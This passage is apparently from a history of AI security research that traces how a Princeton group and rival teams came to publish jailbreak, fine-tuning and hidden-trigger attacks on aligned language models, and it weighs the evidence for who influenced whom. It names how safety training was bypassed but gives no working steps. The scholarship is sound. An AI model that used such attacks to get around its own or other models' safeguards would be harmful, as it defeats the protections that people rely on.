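The timing supports the idea that the earlier work influenced the later. Three teams, one of them from Princeton, published gradient attacks on aligned language models in the summer of 2023, and the other two included people with longer records in the field than anyone at Princeton. Nicholas Carlini had been breaking defences for image classifiers since 2016, and Zico Kolter had helped develop randomised smoothing in 2019. In 2022 Carlini, Kolter and Florian Tramèr co-wrote a paper on certified robustness for images. A year later Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote one of the other two jailbreak papers, and Kolter co-wrote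 the other.

These teams could not have been copying Princeton. Carlini's paper came out within weeks of the group's, too soon for its experiments to have been a response. A more likely common cause is the arrival of suitable targets, with Vicuna released in March 2023 and MiniGPT-4 in April. Since 2019, researchers had been using optimised text to make language models write offensive things, but, as Qi and colleagues point out, those models had no safety training to overcome.

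The same thing happened with fine-tuning. Xianjun Yang and colleagues posted a similar attack on safety training in the same week of October 2023, and two more teams had done so by mid-November. OpenAI's fine-tuning service and Meta's release of Llama-2 had given all of these teams models to test.

Other groups moved to language models at different times. Bo Li's laboratory at Illinois worked on both certified robustness and language models. Wang wrote the doctoral dissertation *Towards Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2023) there under Li's supervision. A dissertation normally takes several years, so this work probably began before Princeton's first jailbreak paper. In 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion, who had built RobustBench with Sehwag, Mittal and others, published simple adaptive attacks that jailbreak leading models.

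The rival explanation accounts well for the gradient attacks, the fine-tuning attacks and the insistence on adaptive testing, but less well for RobustRAG, whose design follows a particular line of patch defences that Xiang had worked on since 2020. Even that influence did not come only from Princeton, because David Wagner, who co-wrote the RobustRAG paper, had helped design another patch defence.

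### What the newcomers contributed

Henderson brought an idea that became central to the later papers. He and colleagues at Stanford had proposed "self-destructing models", which are trained so that fine-tuning them for a harmful purpose works badly. Qi and colleagues discuss this as a possible remedy in the fine-tuning paper, and the first-token paper also cites it. Their re-test of durable safeguards lists work by Henderson first among the earlier attempts. By comparison, the jailbreak, fine-tuning and first-token papers cite three image papers by Mittal's group between them, and each image paper is cited in only one of the three.

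The way the group measured harm also changed. Qi and colleagues drew their test requests from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, but left out some of OpenAI's categories, including tailored legal advice and high-risk government decisions. They argue that a safety test should cover the uses that a company's own terms forbid. This reasoning comes from contracts and regulation more than from computer security. Henderson, who had written about legal liability for harmful AI speech, is its most likely source, though Qi and colleagues do not say who proposed it.

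The papers also discuss policy. In the image jailbreak paper, Qi and colleagues respond to a suggestion by Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, that the EU's AI Act could promote and standardise methods such as training on human feedback. They warn that this training can be easy to bypass once a model accepts images, and say that rules should leave room for better methods. The fine-tuning paper discusses who would be liable if a customer removed a model's safeguards and someone came to harm, and suggests that licences for open models could require modified versions to pass safety checks before release.

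Other ideas came from language modelling. The image jailbreak's central idea came from prompt tuning. Three of the first-token paper's eight authors worked at Google DeepMind. The paper's method for protecting the opening of a reply can be derived from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, a standard way to train chatbots.

By May 2024, researchers from the two sides were writing about how their fields fit together. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), which lists Qi, Yangsibo Huang, Henderson and Mittal as contacts, sets out a common framework for AI safety and AI security because people in the two fields often misunderstood each other's terms. The group would have had less need for this framework if it had simply applied its old methods to a new kind of model.

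### How strong the case is for each claim

The influence of the patch defences on RobustRAG is documented. Xiang worked on both, the RobustRAG paper cites the earlier defences, and Xiang had publicly raised the possibility of extending them.

The image jailbreak clearly continued Qi's work on adversarial examples, since he classified it that way. The group's experience probably made the attack quicker to build and test, especially as two of its patch researchers gave advice. But the method was Mądry's and the idea came from prompt tuning, so the attack does not seem to have required any specific result from the group.

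The hidden-trigger test and the re-test of durable safeguards resemble the earlier work and share authors with it, which is the evidence for influence. In 2022, Qi and Xie designed poisoned data to defeat particular detectors, and they may well have approached language model safeguards the same way. But Zeng and Jia could equally have suggested the trigger. Carlini, Jagielski and Nasr, who co-wrote the re-test, came from outside Princeton, and Carlini had been doing such re-tests for eight years.

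No citation or statement connects the group's earlier work on traffic signs, privacy leaks or synthetic training images to its jailbreak and fine-tuning papers. There is also little evidence that Princeton led the field into language models. The other teams were already at work when its first jailbreak paper appeared. That paper did attract attention, and Qi reports that OpenAI cited it in the safety documentation for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.
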